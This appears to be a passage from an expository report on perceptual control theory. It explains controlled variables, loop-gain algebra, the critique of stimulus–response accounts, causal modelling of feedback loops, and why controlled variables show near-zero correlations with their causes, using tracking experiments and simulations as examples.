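# Controlled variables and causes in the explanation of purposive behaviour

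## What does it mean to keep a variable under control?

In the study of behaviour, a controlled variable is a quantity that an organism or machine keeps near a set value by its own actions, despite influences that would otherwise change it. Examples include body temperature and the gap between a cyclist and the kerb. (Experimenters also use the phrase for a factor they hold constant so that it cannot confound a result.) William T. Powers built perceptual control theory on this idea. According to the theory, organisms act to keep their perceptions at values that they set internally. Powers therefore advised anyone explaining what an animal or person is doing to look for the quantity that stays steady, because the actions change whenever the surroundings do.

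A driver who wants to hold 60 miles an hour on a hilly road presses the pedal further on the climbs, eases off on the descents and presses further again when she meets a headwind. A chart of the pedal's position would look roughly like the profile of the hills, while a chart of the speed would be close to flat. She has no reason to care where the pedal is. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of his papers, Powers makes the same point about a driver steering in a crosswind, who wants the car in its lane and has no preferred position for the wheel. Economists know the example of the driver on the hills too. In the version published in Washington Monthly, she holds her speed so well that it shows no correlation with the pedal's position, an odd result that needs its own section.

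The example supplies the vocabulary.

| Term | Symbol | Meaning | For the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable | p | The quantity that the system's actions keep near a set value despite other influences | Speed, as she reads it |
| Reference value | r | The value at which the system keeps p; an organism sets it internally | 60 mph |
| Output | o | The action by which the system affects p | Pedal position |
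| Disturbance | d | The sum of all influences on p other than the output | Gradient, wind, load |
| Error | r − p | The difference that drives the output | Shortfall below 60 |
| Organism gain | G | Output produced for each unit of error | Extra pedal per mph of shortfall |
| Feedback factor | F | How far one unit of output moves p; a property of the environment | Extra mph per unit of pedal |
| Loop gain | L | The product G × F | How strongly a shortfall counteracts itself |

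Suppose the driver adds 4 millimetres of pedal for every mile an hour of shortfall, and each millimetre adds 5 miles an hour, so that the loop gain is 20. The car then meets a hill that would slow it by 21 miles an hour if the pedal stayed where it was. The car settles at 59, where the shortfall of 1 produces 4 millimetres of extra pedal and so restores 20 of the 21 miles an hour. It stays at that speed because it would slow down if the shortfall were any smaller and speed up if it were any larger. If the driver were twice as sensitive, the shortfall would drop to about half a mile an hour, but the extra pedal would hardly change (4.1 millimetres). Powers describes this general pattern, in which doubling the sensitivity to error nearly halves the error and leaves the action about the same.

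This arithmetic doesn't require measuring the hill. Cruise control, the example in LessWrong's *Control theory*, holds a speed by measuring only the speed, with no information about wind, weight or gradient. A human driver sees the hill coming and may press the accelerator early. This is feedforward, action computed from a sensed disturbance or a prediction before any error appears. How much of behaviour depends on feedforward is a question for later.

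The driver and the car form a closed loop, because the pedal changes the car's speed and the driver adjusts the pedal in response to the speed. In an open loop, the output has no effect on the system's input. The IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control Systems are Ubiquitous* contrasts a thrown ball, whose course nobody can adjust once it is in the air, with an air conditioner, which measures the room's temperature and feeds the reading back. Control also requires negative feedback, which means that the system responds to an error in a way that reduces it. If the response increased the error instead, even small errors would grow.

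### Active control and passive stability

Many things stay in place without being controlled. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when someone nudges it, and a nail keeps a board where it is. Powers remarks that a nail would be enough if the aim were only to hold something at the low end of its range.

The nudge that lifts the ball up the side of the bowl also supplies the energy for its return. Under a constant push, the ball stays displaced because the bowl adds no energy of its own. A control system has a separate energy supply. In Powers's account, the error directs a flow of energy much larger than itself, which comes from outside the loop, such as from fuel in a car or food in an animal. The energy the system spends opposing a disturbance therefore need not, he says, equal the energy the disturbance puts in.

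His best illustration is a powered gun barrel of the kind built during the Second World War. Somebody who leans on the barrel to demonstrate the correcting force will conclude that it has jammed, because a deviation too small to see or feel already makes the motor push back with equal force. Without power, the barrel drops to the deck. With the power on, an operator can swing it about by turning a knob with two fingers, since the knob changes the reference value and the motor moves the barrel to match. By contrast, changing where a ball comes to rest in a bowl requires moving or reshaping the bowl.

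A system can use power without controlling anything. Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, gives the electric fan as an example of an open-loop machine. It draws current but holds nothing about the room steady, whereas a thermostat holds the temperature steady. A system can also reach an end point reliably without controlling anything. Powers complains of a prominent cyberneticist who thought a drop of water sliding down a slope was an adequate model of purposive behaviour. A comparison William James made in 1890, retold in Marken's *The Study of Living Control Systems*, shows what that model misses. Iron filings move to a magnet as directly as Romeo moves to Juliet, but a card in the way stops the filings, while Romeo climbs the wall or goes round it. An outside observer cannot tell from a single push whether a variable is controlled. In Powers's Test for the Controlled Variable,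 the observer disturbs a suspected variable and checks whether the system's own actions cancel the effect.

### Control of input

Powers says that control systems control what they sense and only vary what they do, whereas most people would say that the driver controls her driving. If she controlled the steering wheel, in the sense of holding it at a chosen angle, the car would soon leave the road, because no single angle keeps it there for long.

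Suppose the speedometer reads 3 miles an hour too high and the driver has no other way to judge her speed. She holds the needle at 60, so the car does a very steady 57, uphill and down. Her actions keep the reading steady, and they keep the true speed steady only to the extent that the reading tracks it. Other effects of the pedal, such as fuel consumption and engine noise, are not controlled and vary with the hills.

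Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Engineers call a car's speed an output because it depends on the pedal. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, explains why this usage causes no trouble in engineering. The designer makes sure that the sensor responds only to the effect the customer wants, so when the machine controls its input, the customer sees a controlled output. No one has arranged this match for an outside observer of an animal. The observer may record a different quantity from the one the animal senses, and the animal can control only what it senses.

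Powers attributes some of the confusion to a diagram of a feedback system in *Cybernetics* (1948), by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded the field. An arrow labelled "input" enters from the left and meets the feedback signal at a subtractor. The difference drives the machinery, and an "output" arrow leaves on the right, with the feedback path branching off it. In a machine, the "input" is the reference, which the user sets with a knob to choose a temperature or a bearing. Powers argues that psychologists and physiologists naturally read the word as a stimulus reaching the senses. The diagram then looks like the familiar chain from stimulus to response with a small correction added, and the reference that the organism sets internally is missing. The sensory input belongs at the other end, where the feedback path leaves the output. Powers, Clark and McFarland had already made this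 point in their 1960 paper, but in a note in the reference list that few readers probably saw.

The misreading affects laboratory experiments. In a standard tracking task, a person moves a handle to keep a spot of light on a mark. The textbook diagram that Powers reproduces labels the gap between spot and mark "error" and shows it as the input to a box called "man". But the gap is something the person sees, and it is an error only when the person wants it to be zero. A pilot who wants to lose height, for example, deliberately keeps the artificial horizon above its centre mark. Because experimenters ask their subjects to aim for zero and the subjects do so, their ability to aim for anything else never appears in the data.

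Yin is harsher and blames Wiener himself for placing the comparison outside the organism and so turning the animal into a stimulus–response device. Powers is probably fairer. He treats the drawing as sound engineering that others carried over to animals, and in 1973 he described his own model as a modification of Wiener's. Yin has a good example of what goes wrong, from a 1984 textbook by Camhi. A fly stands inside a rotating striped drum and turns with it, always a little slower than the drum. Camhi calls the difference in speed, or slip, the error signal. Yin replies that the slip is what the fly sees, and so is the controlled variable, and that the fly's reference value for it is zero. But when the reference is zero, the error is the slip with its sign reversed, so both descriptions predict the same turning. The predictions differ only when the reference changes, which may be why the mislabelling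 troubled so few people. Powers accepted that it does no harm when the aim is only practical, such as keeping pilots from flying into the ground.

### Where the idea came from

In 1896 the philosopher John Dewey attacked the reflex arc, the scheme in which a stimulus excites a sense organ, nerves carry the excitation inward and a muscle responds. Dewey argued that stimulus and response are phases of one continuing coordination, a circuit that psychologists had cut into pieces. He had no mathematics for circuits. That came from telephone engineering, where Harold Black of Bell Laboratories worked out around 1930 how to keep an amplifier stable when part of its output feeds back against its input. Control engineers of the 1930s and the war years then built machines to take over jobs such as watching a pressure gauge and adjusting a valve. Powers points out that they first had to work out what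 the person at the valve was doing, so the machines imitated people from the start.

Wiener, Arturo Rosenblueth and Julian Bigelow introduced feedback into the discussion of purpose in a 1943 paper, and Wiener's 1948 book gave cybernetics its name. Powers, who had learned to repair control systems during the war, read Wiener and the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby in 1952. In 1953 he began his own project with the physicist R. K. Clark at a veterans' hospital in Chicago, and the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland soon joined them. Their two-part paper "A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior" appeared in 1960. It moved the reference signal inside the organism and arranged control systems in levels, with higher systems setting the references for lower ones. A book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, and an article in *Science* followed in 1973. Powers, Clark and McFarland had expected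 the theory to be welcomed quickly, and in 1989 Powers wondered how they had misjudged its reception so badly.

### Two strengths of the thesis

Supporters of this view make two claims that are easily confused, and later sections test both. The more modest claim is about method. It holds that investigators should find out which variable an action keeps steady before asking what causes the action. Marken says that applying control theory to living things consists largely of working out which perceptions they control. Powers's 1973 article in *Science* explains why with the example of a rat trained to press a lever when a light comes on. The rat moves right if it is to the left of the lever, and left if it is to the right. It raises a paw that is beside the lever and lowers one that is on it. The same light precedes opposite movements, which make sense together only because of the result they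 all bring about. Powers says in this article that stimuli do cause responses, and that anyone who knew the controlled variable would find the relation between them more regular than before.

Powers went much further in 1978, writing that control theory bypasses the whole set of problems about how people tend to behave in various external circumstances. He compared further work on these problems to research on phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. On this stronger view, stimulus–response research misdescribes purposive behaviour altogether. Yin agrees, arguing that one-way causation is always the wrong account of a control system, that organisms are collections of control systems, and that every attempt to find a function from an organism's input to its output has failed.

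Within the year, the behaviourist William Baum replied in *Science* that Powers was attacking a position behaviourists had abandoned. Baum wrote that they had recognised for over thirty years that responses to stimuli were not enough to explain behaviour, and that B. F. Skinner already defined a unit of behaviour by its effect on the environment, whatever movements produced it. This fairly corrects Powers's picture of his opponents, but it does not settle whether the laws they went on to measure describe the animal or its surroundings. The strong thesis depends largely on that question.

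It also depends on how much of behaviour runs in tight closed loops. Powers's own 1978 classification includes the open-loop case, where the old one-way analysis is correct. This case requires that an organism's actions have no effect on the stimuli that drive them, and he says only that he believes this is impossible in any normal circumstance. He also restricts his analysis to a time scale slow enough for brief transients to drop out. The driver's speed is steady over minutes but not in the second after the road tilts, and a psychologist who measures reaction times is studying that second. Such cases are compatible with the modest rule, since an investigator who looks for a controlled variable and finds none has still learned something about the behaviour.

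## What happens to cause and effect when output feeds back into input?

A supervisor tells a boiler attendant to keep the steam pressure at 300 pounds per square inch, and the attendant watches a gauge and adjusts the burner. Powers (1993), in *The Dispute Over Control Theory*, uses this job to show what control engineers had to explain. The pressure drops whenever someone in another building starts a steam-driven machine, or when the fuel gets poorer, and the attendant sees neither event. The gauge shows the actual pressure but doesn't mark the required one. The reading depends partly on what the attendant has just done, so it is both a stimulus and a consequence at every moment, whereas the usual scheme treats a stimulus as independent of the response and a consequence as dependent on it.

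According to Powers, the engineers wrote one equation for each part of the loop and solved them together. Each variable can have only one value at a time, and that value has to satisfy every equation that contains the variable.

### Solving the loop

The simplest loop needs one equation for the environment and one for the organism:

p = F·o + d

o = G(r − p)

In the environment, the controlled variable is the effect of the output plus the effect of everything else. In the organism, the output is proportional to the error. Both equations contain p and o, so neither gives an answer without the other. Putting the organism's expression for o into the environment's equation gives p = F·G(r − p) + d. Since F × G is the loop gain L, this is the same as p = L·r − L·p + d. The controlled variable now appears on both sides, because the pressure depends on itself by way of the attendant. Collecting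 the two terms gives p(1 + L) = L·r + d, and so:

p = (L·r + d)/(1 + L)

Substituting the other way round gives o = G(r − F·o − d), and the same steps lead to:

o = G(r − d)/(1 + L)

Apart from the constants G and F, only the reference value and the disturbance remain on the right-hand side. The input and the output both depend on these two, which don't depend on anything in the loop.

In Powers's 1978 tracking experiments, a computer added a slowly changing random disturbance to the effect of the subject's handle on the spot of light, or cursor. The subject could see the cursor but could not sense the disturbance itself. Suppose that one unit of handle movement shifts the cursor by one unit (F = 1), that the subject wants the cursor at zero (r = 0) and that the disturbance would push it 10 units up (d = 10). Powers estimated that most practised subjects had a gain of at least 30. With G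 = 30, the cursor settles at 10/31, or about 0.32, and the handle at −300/31, or about −9.68. These values are consistent around the loop, because a cursor 0.32 above the mark is an error of −0.32, which produces a handle position of −9.68, which leaves 0.32 of the original 10 units.

Cancelling most of a disturbance takes a much higher gain than common sense suggests. In *DEMO2*, a tutorial program that builds this loop step by step, Powers (1990) asks the user to disconnect the handle and find the gain at which the output would be equal and opposite to the disturbance, which is 1. When the user closes the loop, the system cancels only half of the disturbance at that gain, because the handle shrinks the error as it moves and a smaller error produces less output. The table shows what happens to a disturbance of 10 at other gains, with F = 1 and r = 0.

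| Loop gain L | Cursor p | Handle o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | −7.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | −9.09 |
| 30 | 0.32 | −9.68 |
| 100 | 0.10 | −9.90 |

As L grows, L/(1 + L) approaches 1 and 1/(1 + L) approaches 0, so p approaches r. G/(1 + L) approaches 1/F, so o approaches (r − d)/F. Neither limit depends on the organism's gain, which makes it harder to infer an organism's properties from its responses (a later section discusses this).

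The relations don't have to be linear. In 1978 Powers let both be curved and obtained solutions of the same form, with slopes that vary from point to point in place of the constants G and F.

### Zero, positive and negative feedback

Powers sorts the relations between an organism and its environment into three types by loop gain. He writes the gain with the opposite sign than this report does, so his "negative loop gain" is a positive L here.

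| Type | L in this notation | Where a disturbance of 10 leaves p (with r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Z, no feedback | 0 | 10 |
| P, positive feedback | Below 0 | 20 at L = −0.5; 100 at L = −0.9; runs away at −1 and beyond |
| N, negative feedback | Above 0 | 0.32 at L = 30 |

The ordinary chain of cause and effect is type Z. If someone unplugs the handle, F becomes zero and the solutions reduce to p = d and o = G(r − d). The disturbance fixes the input, the input fixes the output, and the output has no further effect on the input. (L is also zero when G is zero, but then there is no behaviour to explain.)

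However, Type Z is a poor guide to the other types. With the handle unplugged, the subject with a gain of 30 would push it towards −300 in response to the same disturbance that produced −9.68 when the handle was connected. The response is 31 times as large, although the subject's sensitivity has not changed. An experimenter who used the open-loop response to predict the closed-loop response would be wrong by a factor of 1 + L.

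In type P the organism's action adds to the disturbance. Powers expects such systems to be rare in nature, because useful amplification requires a gain in a narrow band just short of runaway, and the gain is hard to keep there as muscles tire and surroundings change. The formulas apply only to loops that settle. For L = −2 the formula puts the cursor at −10, as if a steady upward push had left it resting below the mark, but a real loop with that gain never comes to rest there.

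Powers infers by elimination that type N is the usual one. Organisms respond to small changes in what they sense, and their actions have marked effects on what they sense, so L must be large in magnitude. Organisms also don't usually run out of control, so L must have the sign that opposes disturbances. This argument is convincing for steering or standing upright, but less so where an action doesn't affect its own stimulus, as when a sprinter starts at the gun. Powers left individual cases to detailed investigation.

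### Why the loop cannot be cut into stimulus and response

Powers shows quantitatively that separating stimulus and response in time does not save the one-way chain. He grants that the approach seems to work when described in words: the gauge falls, the attendant turns up the burner, the pressure rises, and the new reading serves as the next stimulus.

In the cursor example, the handle starts at zero and the disturbance is 10, so the cursor is at 10. The organism's equation then gives a response of 30 × (0 − 10) = −300. That response moves the cursor to −290, which produces a response of 8,700, and the response after that is −261,300. Each round multiplies the distance from the correct answer by −30. The step-by-step calculation converges only if L is between −1 and 1, and at those gains there is hardly any control.

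A real hand doesn't jump to −300, because it takes time to move and the cursor moves along with it. Powers therefore lets the output cover only a fraction K of the distance at each step:

next o = o + K[G(r − p) − o]

Replacing p by F·o + d shows that each step now multiplies the distance from the steady state by 1 − K(1 + L), which is 1 − 31K at a loop gain of 30. The best fraction K is therefore 1/31, which removes the whole distance in one step. At K = 2/31 the multiplier is −1 and the output alternates forever between two values, so the calculation settles only if K is below 2/31.

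| Fraction K | Handle after one, two and three steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −300; 8,700; −261,300 | Diverges |
| 3/31 | −29.0; 29.0; −87.1 | Diverges |
| 2/31 | −19.4; 0; −19.4 | Swings for ever |
| 1.5/31 | −14.5; −7.3; −10.9 | Overshoots, then settles at −9.68 |
| 1/31 | −9.68; −9.68; −9.68 | Correct at once |
| 0.5/31 | −4.8; −7.3; −8.5 | Approaches −9.68 smoothly |

Making the steps shorter does not help unless the fraction shrinks too. In *DEMO2*, Powers explains that steps of a hundredth of a second need a fraction a tenth as large as steps of a tenth of a second. In the limit of very short steps, the rule becomes a differential equation:

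T·do/dt = G(r − d) − (1 + L)·o

Here T is the time the handle takes to cover about 63 per cent of the distance to a new position when the loop is cut. When the loop is closed, the handle covers the same percentage of its distance in only T/(1 + L). If T is 3.1 seconds and the gain L is 30, this time is 0.1 seconds. The response is faster because the hand starts at the same speed as it would if it were moving to −300 with the loop cut, but it only has to reach −9.68.

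The same choice arises in work on causal models. *backShift (2015)*, a method for learning causal graphs that contain cycles, restricts the strength of feedback so that repeated updating converges. In the two-equation loop, the absolute value of L must then be less than 1, which excludes anyone who controls a cursor well. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence (2026)* gives the condition for variables that change continuously, which the loop meets whenever L is above −1. A loop gain of 30 therefore fails the first condition but meets the second.

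Powers calls the swings in such calculations artefacts that have no meaning for the real system. That is true of a hand that starts to move as soon as there is an error. But a long delay before the action takes effect can cause real swings, as when someone adjusts a shower at the end of a long pipe. Powers accepts in his 1978 paper that a stable loop has to trade gain against speed.

The repaired calculation is still a sequence of steps, but at the best fraction each step is only a thirty-first of the one the organism's equation gives, and the stimulus changes before the rest can follow. Bourbon and Powers (1993), in *Models and their worlds*, used a program of this kind to compare the two accounts on a real person, who kept a cursor level with a target that moved up and down at constant speed. They fitted a control model and a stimulus–response model to one minute of tracking. The stimulus–response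 model was the best straight line from target position to handle position. Both models reproduced the minute well. Bourbon and Powers then varied the target's speed at random and added a hidden disturbance to the cursor, leaving both models unchanged. The control model's handle movements correlated at 0.996 with the person's, and the stimulus–response model's at 0.296.

The straight line was easy to beat because it used no information about the cursor. Bourbon and Powers anticipated this objection and conceded that the gap between cursor and target, summed over time, matches the handle's movements and could count as the stimulus. But that stimulus depends at every moment on the response, so the amended model has no independent cause at the start of its chain. The experiment used one person and one-minute runs, so it is more a demonstration than a survey, though the reasoning about the amended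 stimulus doesn't depend on the sample.

### What caused the action?

Suppose someone asks why the handle is at −9.68. The immediate cause is the error of −0.32, which the organism turns into an output 30 times as large. But the error depends partly on where the handle is, so it cannot by itself account for the size of the action. The size follows from the disturbance and the reference value. With the example's numbers, the solutions are:

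p = 0.97r + 0.03d

o = 0.97r − 0.97d

Powers concludes that disturbances are the primary cause of actions, while the reference value is the main determinant of what the system perceives. The claim about perception is correct here, since r has about 30 times as much weight as d in the first line. The claim about action holds only while the reference is constant, because r and d have equal weight in the second line. If the subject decides to hold the cursor at 20 against the same disturbance, the handle moves from −9.68 to 9.68, and the decision accounts for the whole change. In a laboratory the instructions usually fix the reference, so any variation in the action comes from the disturbance. A driver who decides to overtake changes the reference, and so presses the pedal further even on a flat road.

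In the more even-handed 1993 paper, Powers argues that theories of behaviour as a response to stimuli account for the disturbance but not the reference, while theories of behaviour as the execution of commands do the reverse. A command to put the handle in a particular place would fail as soon as the disturbance changed, and the boiler attendant cannot foresee those changes.

Each of the two simultaneous equations describes a causal relation, although Powers encourages the impression that they leave no room for causes when he writes that sequential cause and effect never entered the engineers' picture. An intervention reveals each relation by setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it. If the experimenter clamps the handle at zero, the cursor goes to 10. If the experimenter instead fixes the cursor at 5, the subject pushes the handle towards −150, whatever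 the disturbance. The handle and the cursor therefore affect each other.

Algebra alone does not show which variable each equation governs. The environment's equation can be rearranged as o = (p − d)/F, which has the same steady state but wrongly implies that fixing the cursor at 5 would put the handle at −5. In *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2014) therefore label each steady-state equation with the variable it governs. To predict the effect of fixing a variable, one replaces the equation labelled with that variable and leaves the others unchanged. The method works for loops as well as chains, provided that the system still settles after the intervention.

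Mooij and colleagues represent an intervention as an added feedback term that pulls a variable towards a chosen value with unlimited strength. Their example is keeping the number of wolves at a target by killing any excess and bringing in new wolves when there are too few. By this account, an experimenter who fixes the cursor acts as a control system with a far higher gain than the subject's.

The cursor affects the handle and the handle affects the cursor, which raises the question of whether the action causes itself. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, argues that in physical systems where influences take time to travel, a circle of causes at a single instant results from leaving time out of the diagram. With time included, the cursor's position now affects the handle a moment later, and the handle then affects the cursor's later positions, so no arrow points backwards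 in time. Kalinin still allows circular models as descriptions of the steady state, and *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (2025) recommends them when measurements are too far apart to follow the fastest loop, as can happen with hormones. These descriptions leave out the loop's speed. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* points out that different dynamics can lead to the same equilibrium, just as the fractions 1/31 and 0.5/31 both bring the handle to −9.68.

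Powers described the loop as "a little vortex of causality without a beginning or an end". It's true that no point on the circle has a special claim to be the start. But solving the differential equation for a loop that has been running for a long time shows where each action comes from:

o(t) = (G/T) ∫ e^(−(1 + L)s/T) [r(t − s) − d(t − s)] ds, with s running from 0 to infinity

The handle's position now is a weighted sum of earlier differences between reference and disturbance, with the most recent weighted most heavily. The sum includes no values from after time t, and it leaves no part of the position without a cause. With T at 3.1 seconds and a loop gain of 30, the weights fall by 63 per cent every tenth of a second, so a disturbance that ended half a second ago has almost no effect on the handle's current position.

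## Why is a controlled variable almost uncorrelated with its causes and effects?

In Powers's tracking experiments of 1978, the hidden disturbance could influence the subject only by moving the cursor. Yet the cursor's correlation with either the disturbance, which moved it, or the handle, which the subject moved in response to it, was normally below 0.1, and for well-practised subjects it was frequently zero to two significant figures. The disturbance and the handle normally correlated with each other at more than 0.99 (ignoring the sign, since they move in opposite directions) in runs that typically lasted a minute, and Powers could often reach 0.998 himself.

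The square of a correlation is the share of one variable's variance explained by a straight-line relation with the other. The disturbance accounted for at least 98 per cent of the variance in the subject's actions, and the cursor for less than 1 per cent. Powers remarks that a researcher using any standard experimental design would reject the cursor as contributing nothing to the behaviour. Yet covering the cursor with a strip of cardboard ended control. Powers gives the correlations as typical values, without a table or a number of subjects, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the pattern is easy to reproduce.

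When the subject tracks well, the handle cancels nearly all of the disturbance, and the cursor shows the small remainder. The cursor's correlations with other variables depend on what makes up that remainder. It could be a fixed fraction of the disturbance, an amount that depends on how fast the disturbance is changing, or the subject's own random errors.

### A simulated controller

Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, left the human subject out and simulated a very simple controller in a very simple environment. In this report's symbols, his equations are:

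do/dt = k(r − p)

p = o + d

The environment is the familiar one. The controller differs from the proportional one in the previous section, because here the error sets how fast the output changes and not where it is. The output keeps moving until the error has gone. Engineers call this an integrating controller, since the output is the error added up over time. Kennaway set k to 100 per second, which lets the loop settle in about a hundredth of a second, and held the reference at zero. The disturbance wandered smoothly and at random, so slowly that its values became unrelated only when they were a second or more apart. A run of 1,000 simulated seconds gave these correlations:

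| Pair | Causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and input | Direct, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Input and disturbance | Direct | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | Only by way of the input | −0.999 |

The correlation is near zero between variables that are directly causally linked and nearly perfect between those that are not. The controller was working well at the time, as the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the error. Kennaway uses this ratio to measure how well the controller rejects disturbances.

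### A variable and its rate of change

The first number in the table follows from a short proof. Let x be a variable that stays within fixed bounds, and let x′ be its rate of change. Over the time from a to b:

average of x′ = [x(b) − x(a)]/(b − a)

average of x·x′ = [x(b)² − x(a)²]/2(b − a)

The second line holds because x·x′ is the rate of change of x²/2. Since x is bounded, the quantities in square brackets are bounded too, while b − a can grow without limit. Both averages therefore shrink to zero as the interval lengthens. The covariance of x and x′ is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so it also shrinks to zero, and so does the correlation, provided that x and x′ both keep varying. If x ends where it started, the correlation is exactly zero even over a short interval.

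A bounded variable that rises through a high value must later fall back through it, so high values go with rising about as much as with falling, and the variable is almost uncorrelated with its rate of change. This need not hold for an unbounded variable. The exponential function e^t, for example, grows without limit and equals its own rate of change, so the correlation between the two is 1.

Kennaway's physical example is a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Someone who turns the dial of a variable voltage supply can produce any smooth pattern of current, within the limits of the equipment. He says it would be perverse to deny that the voltage causes the current. Yet their long-run correlation is zero, and this can't be due to causal effects cancelling out, because there is only one causal connection between them.

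With a constant reference, the controller's equation can take the form p = r − (1/k)·do/dt. The input is then a constant minus a multiple of the output's rate of change, so input and output cannot correlate in the long run. Because d = p − o, and p and o are uncorrelated, the variance of the disturbance is the sum of the variances of the input and the output. The correlation of input with disturbance is therefore the input's standard deviation divided by the disturbance's, which is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation of output with disturbance is −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999.

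Kennaway counts correlations below about 0.05 in his table as statistically insignificant, since two unrelated waveforms of this kind correlate by chance with a standard deviation of 0.023. But the disturbance's correlation of 0.043 with the input is the inverse of the rejection ratio, not a result of chance, and he reports that his figures change only in the third decimal place from run to run. A better controller would make this correlation smaller, but more data would not make it vanish. So for this controller the output's correlation with the input is exactly zero, whatever the value of k, while the disturbance's correlation with the input is only small.

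The proof also explains how a variable can guide an action it has no correlation with. The output at any moment is the sum of all past errors multiplied by k. The subject's current action therefore depends on where the cursor has been over a period of time, and a correlation between simultaneous positions doesn't capture this. Kennaway adds that a delay between the output and its effect makes little difference, as long as k is low enough to keep the loop stable. Comparing the input with earlier or later values of the output doesn't reveal a correlation either.

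### Controllers that break the pattern

Not every control system has these low correlations. The proportional controller of the previous section obeys o = G(r − p). With a constant reference and no noise, its output is a linear function of its input, so the two correlate at exactly −1 however high the gain. The input is also a fixed fraction of the disturbance (1/31 of it at a loop gain of 30), and correlation does not depend on the size of that fraction, so the input and the disturbance correlate at exactly 1.

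Noise changes this quickly. Suppose the subject misreads the cursor by a slowly varying random amount m, so that o = G(r − p − m). With r = 0 and F = 1, the loop settles at:

p = (d − G·m)/(1 + G)

o = −G(d + m)/(1 + G)

In the first line, the gain multiplies the misreading but not the disturbance, so at high gain the remainder left on the screen consists mostly of the subject's own misreading. The table compares three such cases with Kennaway's controller. In the noisy cases, the standard deviation of the misreading is a tenth of the disturbance's.

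| Controller | Output and input | Input and disturbance | Output and disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 30, no noise | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Proportional, gain 30, with noise | −0.22 | 0.32 | −0.995 |
| Proportional, gain 100, with noise | 0.00 | 0.10 | −0.995 |
| Integrating, no noise (Kennaway) | 0.002 | 0.043 | −0.999 |

The correlation in the third row happens to be zero because of the round numbers used in the example. At a gain of 300 with the same noise, it would be about 0.07. Noise in the observer's instruments also lowers the measured correlation. If the cursor strays by 0.3 units and the observer measures its position with an error of 3 units, a perfect correlation will be measured as 0.1.

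Real hands probably lie somewhere between the proportional and the integrating controller, as does the loop at the end of the previous section, whose output drifts towards its target with a time constant T. If the disturbance swings at ω radians a second, the correlation between output and input is −1/√(1 + ω²T²). At T = 3.1 seconds, the correlation is −0.25 for a swing every five seconds, −0.72 for one every twenty seconds and −0.95 for one a minute. Powers limited his disturbances to about one swing in five seconds or slower, so a noiseless subject with this time constant would have shown a correlation at least 0.25 in size. Correlations below 0.1 imply that his subjects either were closer to pure integration or were fairly noisy. Powers himself thought that the data suggested an output proportional to the integral of the error.

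The correlations change again when the reference moves. When Kennaway let the reference of his integrating controller wander as much as the disturbance, and independently of it, the output correlated with the input at 0.718. The output was now close to r − d and the input close to r, so the reference drove both. The near-zero correlation (−0.002) was now between the output and the error, the only variable the output directly depends on.

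Kennaway also simulated a proportional controller whose environment does the integrating, and found a correlation of only −0.041 between its output and input. He describes the reference as constant, but it must have varied, because his results list a correlation of 0.997 between reference and input, and a constant cannot correlate with anything. If the reference had been constant, the controller's equation would have made the correlation between output and input −1.

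The popular version of the claim is therefore too broad. Slime Mold Time Mold's *Control and Correlation*, a blog post about a driver who keeps to the speed limit on a hilly road, claims that the correlation is absent in any control system that works properly. A driver who presses the pedal in strict proportion to the shortfall in speed is a counterexample. A lack of correlation also does not prove that control is good. Kennaway slowed his controller until it took a second to settle and gave it disturbances that changed within a tenth of a second, far too fast for it to oppose. Output and input still did not correlate, because the output was still the integral of the error.

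In all these cases, when the reference is steady and control is good, the output still closely mirrors the disturbance, and the input varies much less than it would without the output.

### What better measurement recovers

Slime Mold Time Mold suspects that some other technique might extract what correlation misses, but is unsure whether one exists. For the integrating controller, an easy one is to compare the input with the output's *rate of change*. The two correlate at exactly −1, and the slope of the line relating them gives k.

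The technique is hard to apply in practice because the observer has to guess that the rate of change is the quantity to use, measure the input to within a small fraction of its already small variation, and take samples quickly. Kennaway drove his capacitor with a random voltage and plotted the voltage against the current. Rapid samples traced visible loops, but samples further apart than the time over which the voltage stayed correlated with its earlier values gave a shapeless cloud. At that spacing, no statistical measure could have found the connection, not even one sensitive to curved relations. Similarly, if samples of the controller's output are more than a second apart, the change from one sample to the next has no correlation with the input at the time of the first.

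Even perfect data would not show the direction of causation. Some laboratory power supplies hold the voltage across a capacitor at a chosen value and others hold the current through it, but in both cases the current is proportional to the voltage's rate of change. Measurements of the voltage and current therefore cannot show which kind of supply was used.

Another approach is to measure the disturbance and include it in the analysis. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (Shalizi, 2021) describes a case in which this works. Every morning a householder measures the outdoor temperature and sets the heating or cooling to offset it, with some sloppiness. The indoor temperature is then uncorrelated with the outdoor temperature. But a regression of indoor temperature on both the outdoor temperature and the heating setting gives their true effects, which are equal and opposite. This works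 because the householder's small errors vary the setting in ways the weather doesn't explain, so it would fail if control were perfect.

His householder uses feedforward, which makes the problem easier than usual because the setting responds only to the outdoor temperature, which the statistician has also measured. A feedback controller responds to everything that affects its input, including influences that nobody has recorded. Kennaway simulated this by splitting the disturbance of his integrating controller into a part that the observer can measure and an independent part, contributing a tenth of the variance, that the observer can't. If the observer could measure the whole disturbance, the output plus the disturbance would equal the input, and their correlation would be 1. Without the hidden part, the output plus the measured disturbance correlated with the input at only 0.132, but with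 the hidden part at −0.990. The sum of the known influences on the input therefore closely tracked the unknown influence, with the sign reversed.

Shalizi's regression does no better here. With Kennaway's figures, regressing the input on the output and the measured disturbance gives each of those two variables an estimated effect of about 0.02, when the true effect of each is 1. Once the measured disturbance is held fixed, the output varies mainly to cancel the hidden part of the disturbance. The regression therefore compares cases in which the output differs but the input doesn't, so the output's estimated effect is close to zero. Better control makes the estimate worse, because the input varies less while the hidden part stays the same size.

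### Faithfulness

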